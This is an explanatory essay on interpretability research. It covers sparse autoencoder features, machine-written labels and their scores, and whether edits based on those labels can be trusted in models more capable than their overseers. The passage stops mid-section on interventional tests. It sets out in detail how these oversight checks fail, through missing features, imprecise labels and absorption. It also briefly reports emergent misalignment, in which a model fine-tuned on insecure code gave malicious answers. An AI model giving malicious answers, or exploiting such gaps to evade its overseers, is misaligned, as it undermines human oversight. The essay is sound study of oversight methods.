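# Can edits based on feature labels be trusted in AI models more capable than their overseers?

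## What are features, labels and edits, and what would it mean to trust one?

Large language models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A training process sets these weights. Nobody writes the rules the program follows, so its developers cannot simply look up why it gives a certain answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by studying the network's internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure as breaking the network into simpler parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis.

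Some researchers also change the parts. They find a piece of the network's internal activity described as, say, "deception" or "insecure code", and switch it off. This is attractive for AI safety because it might remove a harmful tendency without anyone first having to catch the model acting on it. But the change relies on the description. If the description is wrong, or if the harmful part never got one, the change does something other than what the researcher believes. This matters most when the model is better than its overseers at the task, because they are then least able to notice the mistake.

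### Activations and neurons

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, which later layers use in their own computations. We can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

In some layers each number is the output of a single unit, called a neuron. Describing these neurons one by one is difficult because a neuron rarely responds to only one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the ideal case, an image classifier in which each neuron fires for a single visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. By contrast, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of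 cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they are the norm. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2.

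The usual explanation is superposition. A space of 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore represent many more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts.

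Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron can have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues work through a toy case with a single neuron that either fires or does not, and four equally common inputs, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the model predicts that input's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two inputs, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the neuron with two meanings because its loss is lower. Partly for this reason, they stopped trying to build networks whose neurons each have one meaning and looked for cleaner units in an existing network instead.

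### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

Those cleaner units are features. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers treat as one unit of meaning, and the common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on recorded activations of the first. It has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature values, most of them zero:

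$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions $v_i$, plus a constant $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i$$

Training adjusts both layers to make the following loss small, averaged over many activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|v_i\|$$

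The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. The second term includes the length $\|v_i\|$ because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every value and stretching every direction to compensate. Neither term measures whether features make sense to people, but researchers later found that the features tend to.

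In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activations.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the full activation as $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$ and keep the error term $\epsilon$ in their analysis as a separate component. This term contains some of what the model uses, and no feature or description covers that part. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE, and the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Sharkey and colleagues also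 cite evidence that the error is partly predictable from the activation, so it is not just noise.

It is an open question whether networks are made of features or features are just a convenient way for people to describe networks. Bricken and colleagues took no position.

### A worked example

Take an activation of only three numbers, $x = (4, 9, 8)$, and let the constant $b$ be zero. Suppose the encoder gives a value of 5 to a feature described as "medicine", with direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, a value of 10 to one described as "flattery", with direction $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, and zero to all others. The reconstruction is

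$$\hat{x} = (3, 4, 0) + (0, 6, 8) = (3, 10, 8)$$

and the error term is $x - \hat{x} = (1, -1, 0)$.

To switch off flattery, set its value from 10 to 0 and put the error term back:

$$x' = (3, 4, 0) + (1, -1, 0) = (4, 3, 0)$$

Later layers now receive $(4, 3, 0)$ in place of $(4, 9, 8)$. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, explains why the error has to stay. Without it, later layers would receive $(3, 4, 0)$, and any change in the model's output would reflect both the missing flattery and the imperfect copy.

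The flattery feature is now at zero, but the activation still points slightly along the flattery direction. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 1.8. "Medicine", whose direction overlaps with that of "flattery", contributes 2.4, and the error term subtracts 0.6. In a real model the overlap between any two directions is usually far smaller, but there are millions of directions. Another option is to remove everything along the flattery direction, which here means subtracting 11.8 units of it instead of 10, but this also removes part of "medicine". *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a formal theory of interpretability methods, counts both procedures as ablation, so two researchers who both report that they "ablated flattery" may have made different changes.

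### Labels are hypotheses

The SAE supplies only directions and values. A person, or more often now another language model, reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a short description, called a label. Lamsiyah and colleagues call such a description a hypothesis. It predicts which inputs will activate the feature or what the feature contributes to the output, and either prediction can be wrong.

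Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature that fired on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program. It also fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages, so a label about Python would have been too narrow. It did not fire on "rihgt" in English prose, which ruled out "typos", and it fired on division by zero, which ruled out "typos in code". They settled on a broad variety of errors in code, and added that they had not shown the feature to cover every kind. At each step of the labelling, someone had to think of the next test and know whether a given piece of code contained an error.

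### Edits

An edit is a change to a model's activations or weights, chosen on the basis of a feature's label.

Ablation removes a feature's contribution while the model runs, as in the worked example. Marks and colleagues used it on a classifier meant to recognise people's professions, in a setting where gender perfectly predicted the right answer. A person went through the features the classifier relied on and ablated those that looked irrelevant to the task.

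Steering adds a direction to the activation or subtracts it: $x' = x + m v$, where $m$ sets the strength. Adding 5 units of flattery to the activation above gives $(4, 12, 12)$. Templeton and colleagues steer by fixing a feature at a chosen value on every token, and they again leave the error term unchanged. When they held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Values around 100 times the maximum typically produced gibberish. Interesting effects typically required values outside the feature's natural range, so a striking steering result is evidence about a model in a state it would not normally reach.

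Ablation during fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. The researcher blocks a labelled feature during this training so that the model does not learn to rely on it. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes a controlled test in a language model for clinical text, where the experimenters blocked either features related to mortality or an equal number related to artefacts in the data. Blocking the artefact features improved the model's predictions, and blocking the mortality features made them worse. If the labels had been arbitrary, blocking either group should have had much the same effect.

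In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) object that ablation deletes a concept entirely, although the model may also need it for legitimate work. This objection applies in either setting. They prefer to remove only the part of each training update that would make the model rely on the suspect direction in new ways, and to leave existing uses of it intact.

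### Problems nobody thought to look for

All of these edits start from a label that somebody has flagged as worrying. An unknown unknown is a problem in the model that the overseer has not thought to look for, and it can arise in three distinct ways.

The harmful concept may be one that nobody suspected. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it started giving malicious answers to unrelated questions about ethics, history and personal advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when they presented the same code as teaching material. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use the case to argue against edits that depend on labels, because the discovery was a surprise and nobody would have known beforehand which concept to ablate. Having an accurately labelled feature for that concept in the dictionary would not have changed this.

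The dictionary may also lack the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion working features to get its own feature, and their largest had about 12 million. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each. Training data also affects which features an SAE finds. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on ordinary text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts have one. A model can still represent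 a concept even when the dictionary has no single feature for it. For example, it can identify New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state".

Even when a feature exists and someone is watching it, its label can be wrong in a way that no test has exposed. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, those sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they were about dated historical events, and in a collection of novels they fitted neither description. The neurons annotated in the study had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports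 something similar for SAE features, which are supposed to be cleaner than neurons. Features that appeared to represent reasoning could be activated by text that contained no reasoning, and suppressed by rewording a piece of reasoning without changing its meaning.

### What a trustworthy edit needs

An overseer who wants to rely on an edit needs four things to be true.

1. The relevant features were found.
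2. Their labels are right.
3. The edit removes what the label names.
4. The effect holds on new inputs.

None of these guarantees the next. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly distinguish between recovering the right features, describing them correctly, identifying what the model actually uses in its computation, and being useful for a task. They stress that success at one does not imply success at another.

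The first condition fails when no one suspects a harm or when the dictionary lacks a feature for it. A larger dictionary helps with the missing feature, but not with a harm that no one thinks to select. A label that is wrong on unfamiliar text violates the second condition, and usually the fourth too.

*Causal Abstraction* defines a successful ablation of a concept as one that degrades the behaviour that depends on the concept and leaves other behaviour unchanged. Ablating "dog" in a model that captions images, for example, should worsen only the captions of dogs. A correct label does not ensure this, because the model may carry the same information along a second path, in which case ablating a feature it uses changes nothing. A successful edit does not prove that the label is correct, either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an intervention changed a model's answer as intended,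 but through a route that the model did not use before the intervention.

When a small model does a familiar task, people can check much of this by looking at the outputs, because they know, for example, what a good caption for a picture of a dog is. They lack that knowledge when the model is more capable than its overseer. The overseer is the person, or the people and tools together, who must judge whether the model is safe.

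*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the situation relative to a task, as one where the overseers lack skills or knowledge they need to do the task reliably or to judge how well the model does it. In the paper's experiment, this also depended on the person and the time available. The researchers gave exam questions from many specialised fields to five people, and four of them averaged 57% without help. The fifth scored 84%, higher than the model's best result, and was left out because the experiment needed participants who knew less than the model. On a reading task, a five-minute limit put most people in the same position, because they could have understood the story but had no time to read all of it.

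A model can be more capable than its overseer in one domain and less capable in another, so some of its labels are easier for the overseer to check than others. Some models predict the structure of a protein from its sequence, which, as Sharkey and colleagues note, people cannot do at all. An overseer of such a model could still read the examples and confirm that a feature fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Reading the examples is not enough to check a label for proteins likely to misfold, because the overseer would need a laboratory result or some other source of answers besides the model.

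## How are labels written and scored, and what do the scores miss?

Templeton and colleagues ran several rounds of hand-made tests to settle on a label for one feature, which concerned errors in code. No team can do that for millions of features, so researchers use language models instead, an approach known as automated interpretability. One model, the explainer, reads text on which a feature fires and proposes a label. Another, the scorer, uses only the label to predict where the feature fires in other text. The label gets a higher score when these predictions are more accurate.

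An overseer choosing what to edit may see little more than a feature's label and score. A high score is evidence, but for a narrower claim than most readers would assume.

### The first version, for neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI for single neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 saw excerpts on which a neuron fired strongly, with the activation for each token, and wrote a short explanation. Another run of GPT-4 then received the explanation and some text, and guessed the neuron's activation on each token. Researchers call this simulation scoring. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$ and $s_t$ is the guess, the score is the correlation between them:

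$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation to it.

Most explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI said in its announcement that most of those neurons were not very interesting. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes, gives an average of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. Bills and colleagues raised the average in that layer to 0.718 by searching for directions that GPT-4 could explain well. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit GPT-4's guesses better, and repeated. Because this search optimises the score, the higher average does not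 show that GPT-2 uses those directions.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to these explanations, under which a neuron must fire on all the text that fits its explanation and on no other text. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates.

In their summary, Atkinson and Feucht also report that a larger explainer improved scores slowly, while a larger model under study made them fall sharply. This is a bad trend for anyone who wants to oversee a very capable model. SAE features have since proved much easier to explain than neurons, but in every experiment described below that uses an explainer, the explainer is more capable than the model under study, an advantage that the overseer of a frontier model does not have.

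### The version for SAE features

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and released their tools, which several later studies use. They first run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature fires. For each feature, the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, then receives 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed, and returns one short description of what the passages have in common. For a feature that fires on "return", "back" and "retreat", the label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

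The choice of passages affects the label. For one feature, the strongest examples produced a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the feature's whole range produced a broader label that also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and the scorer's accuracy on whole passages rose from 74% to 93%. For another feature, the strongest examples produced a clear label about food, with 89% accuracy, while the wider sample produced a vague label about prepositions and articles, with 54%. Labels written from wider samples score better on average, but they sometimes miss a pattern that is plain in the strongest examples.

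Simulation is expensive because the scorer must produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that yes-or-no predictions are enough, since a feature is off on almost every token and most of its variation is in whether it fires at all. They prefer two cheaper tests. In detection, the scorer reads a passage and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the scorer reads a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature fires on those tokens. The prices below assume 100 test passages per feature.

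| Score | The scorer's task | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 3.1 70B | Same, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, token by token | Guess the activation on every token, one at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |
| Simulation, all at once | Guess all activations in a single pass | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens are the right ones | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | Judge whether the feature fires in the passage | $588 | $5,500 |

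Single-pass simulation needs token probabilities that providers of closed models do not offer, so outside researchers often have only the most expensive option.

In their main tests, Paulo and colleagues scored each label on 100 passages where the feature fires and 100 where it does not. The median score was 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, against 0.51 for labels assigned to features at random. The scores also track people's judgements of label quality. When people rated 81 labels against passages of text, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

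Different scoring methods can also give the same label very different scores. "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" got 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the right verbs once they were marked, but such verbs occur in so many passages that it could not tell which passages activate the feature. A label about web links with query parameters got 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer recognised the links but not the part of a link on which the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

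All three scores concern the text that makes a feature fire, not how the model's output changes when someone alters the feature. Measuring that change requires an experiment on the model itself.

### Why 95% accuracy can mean almost no precision

The feature fires on half of the passages in such a test but on only a tiny share of ordinary text, so a label that does well on the test can do very badly on ordinary text.

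Suppose a feature fires on one token in 10,000, and a scorer using its label flags 95% of the tokens where the feature fires and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, is then 95%.

If the feature fires on 100 of a million tokens of ordinary text, the scorer flags 95 of those 100. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 999,900 tokens, or 49,995. The feature fires on only 95 of the 50,090 flagged tokens, or about 0.2%.

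This last figure is the label's precision. The share of real firings that the scorer flags is its recall. If $p$ is the share of tokens on which the feature fires, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Balanced accuracy does not contain $p$ at all, so it cannot register how rare the feature is.

Many features fire on fewer than one token in 10,000. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% of the features in a layer fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, which is at most one token in 50,000. Precision is higher when whole passages are flagged instead of single tokens. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 could fire in up to 0.32% of 32-token passages, and precision could reach about 6%, so most of the flags would still be wrong.

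For an edit, both kinds of error matter. Take a feature with the label "flattery". If precision is low because the label is too broad, the feature is off in most of the text that the label describes, and ablating it changes nothing there. If recall is low, the feature also fires on text that the label does not mention, and ablation has effects that the overseer did not expect. (Some of the errors will be the scorer's own misjudgements rather than the label's fault, and the score alone does not separate the two.)

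A test of ordinary size cannot rule the problem out. For half of the flags in the example to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,500. Even a scorer with a 3% false-alarm rate has about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 100 examples where the feature is off, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 such examples per feature. At the prices above, fuzzing 100,000 features with Llama on that many examples would cost around $200,000 instead of $676.

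Choosing harder examples is more efficient than adding more of them. In a July 2024 report on an early version of the same tools, the research group EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Random passages are unlikely to expose the broad label, because few of them contain "stop". A useful test would include "stop" in other settings, such as "bus stop". EleutherAI tried to find such passages by taking text on which similar features fire, but considered the approach unfinished. Paulo and colleagues also say that the scoring process needs a better way to choose passages where the feature is off.

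EleutherAI also ran the test in reverse. A model was given a label and wrote ten passages that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of 300 GPT-2 feature labels, the passages did not activate the feature. The labels may have left out necessary context, or the model may have written poor examples.

### One label can fit many features

Even a label with perfect precision and recall may not identify a feature, since other features may fit it equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often this happens among 722 features that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand in the models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features have only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them share a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" belongs to 101 features across 18 layers.

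McCann expresses the loss in bits. Picking one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits missing. A reader who knows the label is about as uncertain as someone choosing among $2^{2.85} \approx 7$ equally likely features.

Two features that have the same label and fire on the same test passages must get the same detection score, however different their roles in the model. According to the notes that came with the labels, one "plural nouns" feature fires in algebra, another fires in scientific text, and a third predicts the word "were". Ablating one of these features therefore does not remove the concept of plural nouns from the model.

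The problem is probably less severe in dictionaries in general than these numbers suggest. Many of the features come from the same small area of grammar, as McCann notes for Gemma, and some of the overlap is between two separate models, where it could not mislead someone editing one of them. A model may also represent one concept in several layers for good reason. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide even more often, but did not test this. Exact matches may well be rarer among them, since the labels in Paulo and colleagues' examples are often full sentences, but two long labels can differ in wording and still fit the same text.

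McCann proposes a direct test for this problem. For each feature, McCann would find others that fire on similar text, then collect pairs of passages, one where only the original feature fires and one where only its neighbour does. The scorer should give the first passage a higher probability. A label that fits both features equally well will score about 0.5, even if it does well on detection. McCann has not yet run the test, which would take about 32 times as much compute as detection with eight neighbours and four pairs for each.

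### A feature can stay off where its label applies

A feature labeled "harmful requests" may fire on only some harmful requests, although the label suggests that it fires on them in general. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a feature fires on new text that resembles text known to activate it.

One test of a feature's sensitivity starts with 15 short passages that activate the feature. GPT-4.1-mini writes ten more of the same kind, and the feature's sensitivity is the fraction of these new passages on which it fires. The test uses no labels, so a bad label cannot distort the result. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

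Most features did well. But among 1,347 features whose labels looked most reliable, with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (about 2%) fired on no more than a fifth. These features came from a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B.

To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with genuine examples and unrelated text, and had people judge them without knowing which was which. The judges rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's known examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones. They judged only one of the 62 failed passages to be unrelated.

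One known cause is feature absorption. A dictionary may contain a feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Because training penalises the use of many features at once, the mathematics feature may end up inactive whenever the algebra feature fires. Its known examples still fit the label "mathematics", but an overseer who ablates it leaves the algebra feature untouched.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. Enlarging the dictionary is the usual remedy for missing rare concepts, so an overseer who does this may get features that cover each concept less completely.

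These figures may also be too favourable for safety work. Tian and colleagues could test only features that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, and they dropped features that stopped firing when the surrounding text was shortened. In the largest dictionaries, these two filters removed 79% of the features. The remaining features were common and fairly simple. A feature for a dangerous behaviour might well be rare and depend on a long context.

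### Random networks also get good scores

A label may also score well without reflecting anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version kept the original embeddings, the numbers that stand for each token when it enters the network. Another randomised the embeddings too, and a third used the models as they were before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so a repeated token got a different input each time.

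Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features sampled from each SAE. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could tell trained from random single-layer networks by their scores.

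Random networks get good scores because they still turn each word into a consistent pattern of numbers. An SAE can therefore find a feature that fires on the word "trainers", and an explainer can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, most features fired on only one or a few tokens. In the trained network, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, and some of those still had labels that scored well. Only training produced features of this kind, but the average score did not distinguish them from the simple ones.

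Individual labels show how loosely a label can fit its examples. In one fully randomised network, the strongest examples for a feature contained "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer labelled the feature as nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something.

Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score does not show that the features reflect anything complex or learned, but they do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. Paulo and colleagues instead tested an untrained SAE on a trained model, and fuzzing scores fell to 0.55, barely above the 0.51 for random labels. The scores can therefore help detect an untrained SAE, but features from an untrained language model may still score well.

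Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested an intermediate case. They started the feature directions at random and limited how far they could move during training, so that each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction (1 would mean no change). On a real language model, this restricted SAE scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. The restricted features were not purely random, because a similarity of 0.8 allows a learned part 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. Still, letting the directions train freely raised the score by only 0.03.

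They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and many rare, so they could check which features the SAEs recovered. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common, and the best recovered 43%. An overseer could have high-scoring labels for everything in such a dictionary and still be missing most of the true features.

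### Is the dictionary at fault, or the explainer?

A label may score badly because the explainer missed a pattern or because there was no pattern to find. This difficulty arose in a small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, which compared three ways of labelling 40 features in Gemma 3 27B, with recent Claude models as explainer and scorer. All three scored near chance on detection and fuzzing. The author first thought that either the labels or the tests must be somewhat broken.

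On reflection, the author blamed the way the experiment divided the examples. One method wrote its labels from a feature's five strongest examples, but the scorer used the sixth to the fifteenth, which often had little to do with the label. For one feature, the top three examples mentioned Redbubble, a website that prints designs on merchandise, while the seventh was a note about a software fix and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit. The other two methods used a tool that describes activations in words. For these, the author suggested that the activations might already correspond less closely to the words of the input by two-thirds of the way through the model, where the features came from. Neither explanation has been tested, and 40 features is a small sample. It is also unclear whether a better explainer would have found anything in common between examples as different as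 those for the Redbubble feature.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system to answer that kind of question and tried it on 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. Three explainers, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, each describe every feature. Each description then gets three scores. Llama scores the descriptions on fuzzing and detection. The third score, which needs no scorer, measures whether the description is numerically closer in meaning to passages where the feature fires than to other passages. A person then works through three stages.

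1. The person compares features whose directions are similar. If two of them divide a concept at an arbitrary point, the dictionary is at fault. One feature fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had a feature of its own. Each label was accurate, so only a comparison could reveal the problem.
2. The person looks for a pattern in the examples of a single feature, then checks whether the explanations match it. If they do, the feature counts as well explained.
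3. For the remaining features, the person decides what went wrong. If the examples show a pattern of spelling, wording or topic that the explanations omit, the explainers are at fault. If the examples show no common pattern, the fault again lies with the dictionary, and the feature counts as noisy.

The distinction matters because a better prompt may help an explainer that missed something, whereas fixing a noisy feature requires a new SAE.

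Three experts each spent about two hours assigning 138 to 168 labels by hand, and a simple classifier then extended their judgements to the other features. This method classed 45 to 51% of the features as well explained, 43 to 46% as noisy, and 5 to 9% as failures of the explainers. If that is right, better explainers would fix only a small part of the problem.

These percentages are not very reliable. Kim and colleagues checked 233 features against a reference set that one of them had built with the help of Claude Opus 4.8. The experts' labels reached a macro-F1 of 0.60 to 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and weights each category equally. The classifier reached only 0.23 to 0.29, yet it produced nearly all of the labels counted in the percentages. The reference set reflects one researcher's reading of the categories, and it deliberately included many ambiguous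 features, which would have lowered the results. A stronger finding is that a version using cut-offs on the automatic scores instead of human judgement classed 58% of the reference set's noisy features as well explained.

DECODE has no correct answers to check against, so it treats agreement among the three explainers as a sign of reliability. It breaks their descriptions into phrases, groups similar ones, and rates consensus highest for phrases that all three produced. But agreement is good evidence only if the explainers would make different mistakes. Language models learn from much the same text, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may reflect a shared bias. The automatic scores are meant as a second check, but Llama graded some descriptions that it had also written.

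Agreement also influenced one of the three experts, who tended to read the shared phrases before the examples and later reversed three judgements after a closer look. The other two formed their own view first and did not have this problem. Single experts had macro-F1 scores of 0.37 to 0.41, and pooling all three experts' judgements raised the score to 0.62. Most of the gain came from replacing the classifier's guesses with human labels, and a smaller part came from majority votes.

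Pooling does not help when none of the experts can see the pattern. OpenAI's 2023 announcement listed, among the method's limits, concepts that people do not understand or have no words for. A feature for such a concept would probably look noisy to all three experts and all three explainers, and DECODE would count it as a fault in the dictionary.

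## Do experiments on what a feature does give firmer labels?

The text that activates a feature can show what it responds to, but the effect of an edit depends on what the feature does to the model's output. A feature labeled "flattery" might fire when a user flatters the model, or it might make the model flatter the user. Ablating it makes the model less flattering only if the feature helps produce the model's flattery.

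Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that, when active, makes the model produce words related to reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. An overseer who kept only features with high detection scores would discard this one, even though its effect is much easier to state than its trigger.

Such mismatches are common. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write two descriptions of each of 250 features in Gemma 2 2B. One described the text that activates the feature, and the other the words that become more likely when the agent amplifies it. Both descriptions passed their tests for 215 features, but they differed in meaning for 70.7% of these. Most pairs were still related. For example, a feature that activates on "tourism" promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu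 and Puglia. But the researchers found no connection for about 7% of the 215, including a feature that activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". A language model helped sort the pairs, so the exact shares are uncertain.

### Two tests of a label

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* uses two tests to separate what triggers a neuron from what the neuron affects, and applies them to GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2.

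The observational test checks whether a neuron fires on everything its label names and on nothing else. If $S_E$ is the set of inputs that the label $E$ names, and $a(q)$ is the neuron's activation on input $q$, the label is right only if, for every input in the test,

$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in S_E$$

The researchers sampled 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label, and the researchers tested the neuron on sentences containing them. They also searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those passages fitted the label. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the inputs that fitted its label, and only 50% of the inputs on which it fired did fit the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence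 about the Declaration of Independence.

Labels this inaccurate could score above 0.8 because the simulation score used only ten excerpts per neuron, the five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can affect the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score even though half of what it names is wrong. Among the 300 labels, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the stricter test.

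The interventional test checks whether the model uses the neuron to carry the concept. Suppose a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researcher runs it on that sentence again, but gives the neuron the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. In symbols, with $b$ for the sentence about 2023, $s$ for the sentence about 2000, and $z$ for the neuron's value on $s$,

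$$\tau(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)) = \tau(M(s))$$

where $M$ is the model's run on a sentence, the subscript marks the swapped value, and $\tau$ reads off the answer.

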